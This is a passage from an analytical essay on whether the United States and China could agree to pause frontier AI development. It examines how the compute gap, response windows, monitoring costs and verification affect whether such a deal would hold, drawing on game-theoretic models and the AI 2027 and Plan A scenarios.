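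Even with equal numbers of chips, the two countries may not face an equal threat. If the American economy depended more heavily on AI, China could come out ahead after both lost their data centres, and could use that advantage in every later argument. The reviewer also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes a similar point about inspections, where somebody would have to decide whether a discrepancy in the compute records was an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project.

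Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose. He said that public research and a credible sanction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, and he invited the reviewer to propose something better. The 1972 freeze on launchers partly supports him, since the two powers kept to it despite disagreeing about what to count. But a breakdown then would have sent them back to building missiles, whereas under *Plan A* it could wreck a large part of both economies. A more damaging sanction gives each government more reason to want to know in advance what could trigger it.

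### Whether Beijing thinks it is losing

China's acceptance depends on its leaders expecting to fall behind, and they may not. The reviewer puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and many other technologies. The reviewer argues that a rising power would have to become very pessimistic within just a few years to accept such invasive inspections for fear of being left behind.

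Kokotajlo conceded much of this. He wrote that the argument for Chinese interest in a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that the United States would then be more likely to want one. He added that "in general the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal".

His reply works if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. A deal is harder to reach when both are confident than when only one is. Suppose the United States still expects to reach 90 points, while China expects to draw level at 50 and would give up five points to avoid the race. China would then accept no American share above 55, which rules out a freeze at 70. The United States would have to give up at least 35 points to get any deal.

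Friedman doubts that fear of being overtaken explains Chinese policy. The Communist Party wants technological independence and control at home, and may prefer weaker AI of its own to stronger AI under foreign inspection. China's refusal of nuclear talks since 2019 is consistent with this view, but also with the view that China is waiting to catch up.

China might also sign without meaning to comply. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog writes that the authors give a secret Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of winning and conclude that it would not be worth trying, but argues that China would gain from signing anyway because the agreement would slow the Americans. This is a good objection to calling the deal safe for the leader, but a weaker reason to expect cheating, since China would also get the American slowdown by complying, and inspectors' discovery of a secret project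 could end that slowdown.

### When the follower threatens war

The third scenario with a large compute gap comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of inspection methods that includes some short hypothetical futures. In the second of these futures, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war. The agreement that follows puts most of the monitoring on the United States.

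It makes sense to concentrate inspections in the United States, which has 80 percent of the chips and at least four times as many as China. Hidden American chips would also endanger China much more than hidden Chinese chips would endanger the United States. But the United States would be opening the world's most advanced laboratories to people who work for its closest rival, so monitoring could shrink the American lead even if the treaty itself did not. Scher and Thiergart look for ways to limit this, such as hardware that confirms what a chip is doing without disclosing the details, but most of the methods they examine still need years of research.

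The leader in this scenario agrees to a deal because it fears a war. Without that threat, the same gap could be a reason not to make one. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States protects its lead with strong export controls and very good security. Washington could then regulate its own companies without worrying about foreign ones, at least for a while. Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 describes a similar future, the first of two, in which America has successfully defended its compute advantage.

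Export controls also keep chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to join an agreement and so makes monitoring easier. But they give the excluded country a stronger grievance and less to lose.

*AI 2027* suggests what a country that is falling behind might do. As the gap grows, Chinese leaders discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, then steal a model and later consider stealing another. By the end of 2027, they are thinking about war because they cannot get a slowdown. The United States also uses a kind of force, and in February 2028 its cyberattacks and the precautions they require are slowing DeepCent by 40 percent.

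Theft can close the gap in models quickly, but it doesn't change the compute gap and may work only once before the victim improves its security. Sabotage slows the rival without helping the saboteur advance. An attack on Taiwan, which supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips in the story, would stop new deliveries but leave the chips already in American data centres running, so it would help China least when China was most desperate.

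A threat of war also has to be believable. Fearon's article on the causes of war explains why a declining state may fight early: its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the rival's future strength. China could reason this way if it expected a permanent American monopoly. But a war with a nuclear power might harm China more than second place in AI would, and American leaders know that. The president in *AI 2027* hears the threats and decides to race anyway.

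The followers in earlier arms races, such as Japan in 1922 and the Soviet Union in 1972, did not win limits by threatening to attack, perhaps because they expected to survive in second place. If Chinese leaders came to believe that second place in AI meant the end of their rule, a threat to attack would be more credible, and so would the danger that they might carry it out before the two sides could agree on terms.

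Friedman sees a related danger in placing data centres within a rival's reach. Exposed data centres cannot be used to retaliate, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack. They are also enormously valuable, so a government that suspected an attack might seize or destroy the other side's first. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. These steps would require much less of the leader but would also do less to reassure a follower that feared being left behind for good.

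## How the size of the gap affects whether a pause on AI would hold

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop improving their most advanced AI, as they do for five years in *Plan A*. Either could carry on in secret. The other's response window is the time it would have to find out and restart its own research before it lost its position. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long this window is, how it changes during a pause, and how that affects the cost of enforcing a deal. Gan takes some inputs from the AI Futures Project and makes up others, so the dates below illustrate an argument and are not forecasts.

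### How long a leader can stop

In Gan's model the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* points of capability a month, and learning from the leader closes a share *d* of the remaining gap *G* each month, so its total speed is *a* + *dG*. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader halted, the leader's raw lead is *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months. But the follower takes longer than that to catch up:

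*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months.

Catching up takes longer than it would at the follower's starting speed because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 40 points, the follower's own research adds one point a month, and copying closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts by gaining five points a month, which would close the gap in eight months. But halfway there, copying adds only two points a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing, so closing the whole gap takes about 16 months.

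Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and AI helps with the work. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months, a figure suggested by the AI Futures Project, to catch a leader that has stopped. For both numbers to hold in the model, the follower must get 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share for China, and if it is smaller, a six-month lead would last less than 12 months after the leader stops.

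A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for good if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In the example, that takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's argument that the United States could regulate its own companies first. But as the gap shrinks, a slow leader still has less time to respond, even if the follower never overtakes it.

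### What it costs to deter cheating

A joint pause could last longer than a year, because neither side gains on the other while both comply. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and a two-year joint pause with safety research lowers it to 7 percent. The 7 percent figure applies only if the danger ends once one country finishes developing the most advanced AI. If the other country also finishes, that figure rises to 79 percent.

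Gan uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to find out whether the two governments would comply with a pause. A breakout, meaning a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time, is worth 3.2 to the government that attempts it. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each, a race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. Because a race is better than waiting, each government can believe the other would restart development if it discovered cheating.

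The deal must pass two tests. First, inspectors must be likely enough to uncover a breakout in time. A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more. If the response window is *w* months, deterrence therefore requires at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or 0.383/*w*, findings a month. Second, monitoring must cost each side no more than it gains from the pause. Monitoring costs each government 27 times the number of findings a month, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month.

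With a 12-month window, only 0.032 findings a month are needed to deter cheating, and a deal is possible. The shortest window that allows a deal is 6.9 months. Below that, the drawbacks of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweigh the benefits of the deal.

These inspections would be weak. At 0.032 findings a month, a discovery would take 31 months on average, and a government that tried to break out would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with all the monitoring the two sides would pay for, about half of breakouts would succeed. On average, a government wouldn't gain by cheating, but one that thought a rival's breakout would ruin it might not accept those odds. Holding a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either side would buy.

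### Why the deal gets harder to keep

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and can close the same gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Findings needed a month | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
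| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The deal fails at month 18.9, when it becomes worth no more than a race, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

How long the deal lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the deal survives to month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause in the example. If monitoring costs twice as much, the deal never starts. A government that needs two months to restart its research can rely on the deal only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the deal to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

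The deal would also fail sooner if compute grew faster. If compute doubled every three months, the deal would fail at month 10.9. This is a reason to limit the supply of new chips as well as the training of new models. In *Plan A*, the two governments do both, so the window might shrink more slowly than in Gan's example.

### Closer rivals

The follower in the main example does little research of its own, about as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Gan also considers stronger followers that start six months behind but depend less on copying.

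| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start, months | Deal lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 | Never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow a deal to start, but Gan's formula implies that the deal would fail after about five months.

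China may be closer to the second row than the first. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States has an 11-to-1 advantage in compute, which would give China about 9 percent of the American total. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run at about 30 percent of the American speed. On these rough numbers, a deal would last less than eight months.

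Equal powers may therefore agree on fair terms more easily but find them harder to keep. Gan's results on what each country would win are consistent with this. In the main example, each country gets an equal share of control after a race. If the leader instead expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from a pause that kept it in second place, and the deal would fail at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fail at month 2.9. So equal stakes help a pause hold, but equal research capacity makes it harder to sustain.

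Equal capability raises a different problem, because any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, two equal countries can never start a deal. If it takes 12 months, the deal lasts until month 12.4. If it takes 18, the deal lasts until month 22.8, longer than in the main example. Equality is most dangerous when a small lead can decide the contest, as both governments in *AI 2027* believe it can.

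Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a more favourable account of parity. They model two competing firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In one outcome, the follower races until it draws level while the leader eventually waits, and then both advance only as fast as safety improves. The firms need no treaty, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. But if new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a cheater can build a lead before its rival reacts. Restraint then cannot survive when risk is low, can survive at intermediate risk only if the rival's reaction is delayed briefly, and can survive any delay when risk is high.

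### Widening the lead

The leader could also lengthen its response window by slowing the follower. In Gan's example, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9 months. Chip controls resemble the first measure, and better security at AI labs resembles the second. Because the two cuts differ in size, the example doesn't show which measure works better. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a 10 percent cut in either rate adds about 0.6 months.

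A leader with more time can tolerate slower inspections. This is a better argument for a large American lead than the claim that it would make China eager for a deal. But a larger lead might also raise the share that the United States expected to win in a race, and the results on unequal stakes suggest that this would make China more tempted to cheat. Gan notes that the two effects would work against each other but does not estimate which is stronger.

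China would also need time to respond to an American breakout, and a wider American lead would not provide it. The main example assumes that the follower's government has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrank as compute grew, and an American breakout needed 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the deal would fail at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. *Plan A* takes the opposite approach and has companies publish their research. That should reassure China, but the United States would lose the extra time its lead had given it as the countries drew level.

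### How far to trust the dates

Gan assigns values to survival and control without evidence, and the main example gives both countries the same values. Gan also assumes that monitoring never gives a false alarm, so neither government ever restarts AI development because of one. The cost of monitoring includes the resources it uses but not the danger of exposing secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare. If either government counted that danger, it would pay for less monitoring and the deal would fail sooner.

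The example also treats falling behind temporarily as a decisive loss. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full three years, the follower would pass the point where the leader had stopped. But the leader would finish development first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, perhaps in a war.

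A pause can also be harder to enforce when a race looks very dangerous. If governments believed that a race carried an 80 percent risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even if the follower broke the pause. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it from cheating. Gan finds that a deal becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and stops being possible at month 10.4. The fear that persuades the president to offer a deal in *Plan A* could make an American threat to restart harder to believe.

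Gan's general point, that a country's time to respond shrinks as compute grows, is more reliable than any of the dates. It holds in every variation in which the country has some time to respond at the start.

### Knowing how close a rival is

Inspectors would also tell each country how far its rival had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can improve their chance of winning a race by cutting back on safety. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and take more risks if they learn that they are close. In the model, knowing each other's progress is more dangerous than not knowing it only when a small lead is enough to decide the race.

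They illustrate this with two Cold War races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the other race, the Soviet Union openly showed that it was slightly ahead by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both races involved the same rivals at the same time, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of information from that of the wider rivalry. But the missile race does show that a country can fear falling behind while it is ahead.

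The size of the gap can also affect whether the follower takes risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower that is not very capable, or not very hostile to the leader, does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work finds a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

Detecting a rival's actions faster does not always help either. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms can stop permanently, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race forever, because whichever stops first loses ground before the other notices. A short enough delay makes stopping worthwhile. But when the firms only partly trust each other, shortening the delay slightly can make matters worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the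 other has stopped.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI lab that can publish evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the lab has pulled ahead, and the competitor may speed up. Labs with a valuable lead therefore stay silent more often. The American and Chinese governments could face the same problem with their incident channel, since an alert about a dangerous new model would reveal to the other side that the model exists.

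### How a pause would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when countries should relax a limit on the compute used to train AI. The best test would be whether AI had become safe enough to develop further, but governments might disagree about the answer. A fixed date is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't show that AI is safe.

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and expects that a larger gap would let negotiators choose a more accurate test, even if it is harder to verify and has less precedent. This depends on the leader caring most about the risks of AI. Finke does not model the claim, but it fits Gan's results. A leader with a long response window has time to argue about whether AI is safe yet, while rivals only a few months apart might fear that the other was arguing to gain time.

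The agreement Finke recommends would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

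Four months' notice of withdrawal is short compared with the six months required by the ABM Treaty and the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. It could still matter between close rivals. If a follower with equal compute needed 4.4 months to catch up, the notice would nearly double the leader's time to respond. But a government that wanted to surprise its rival would break the agreement without giving notice, so the two sides would still need inspectors.
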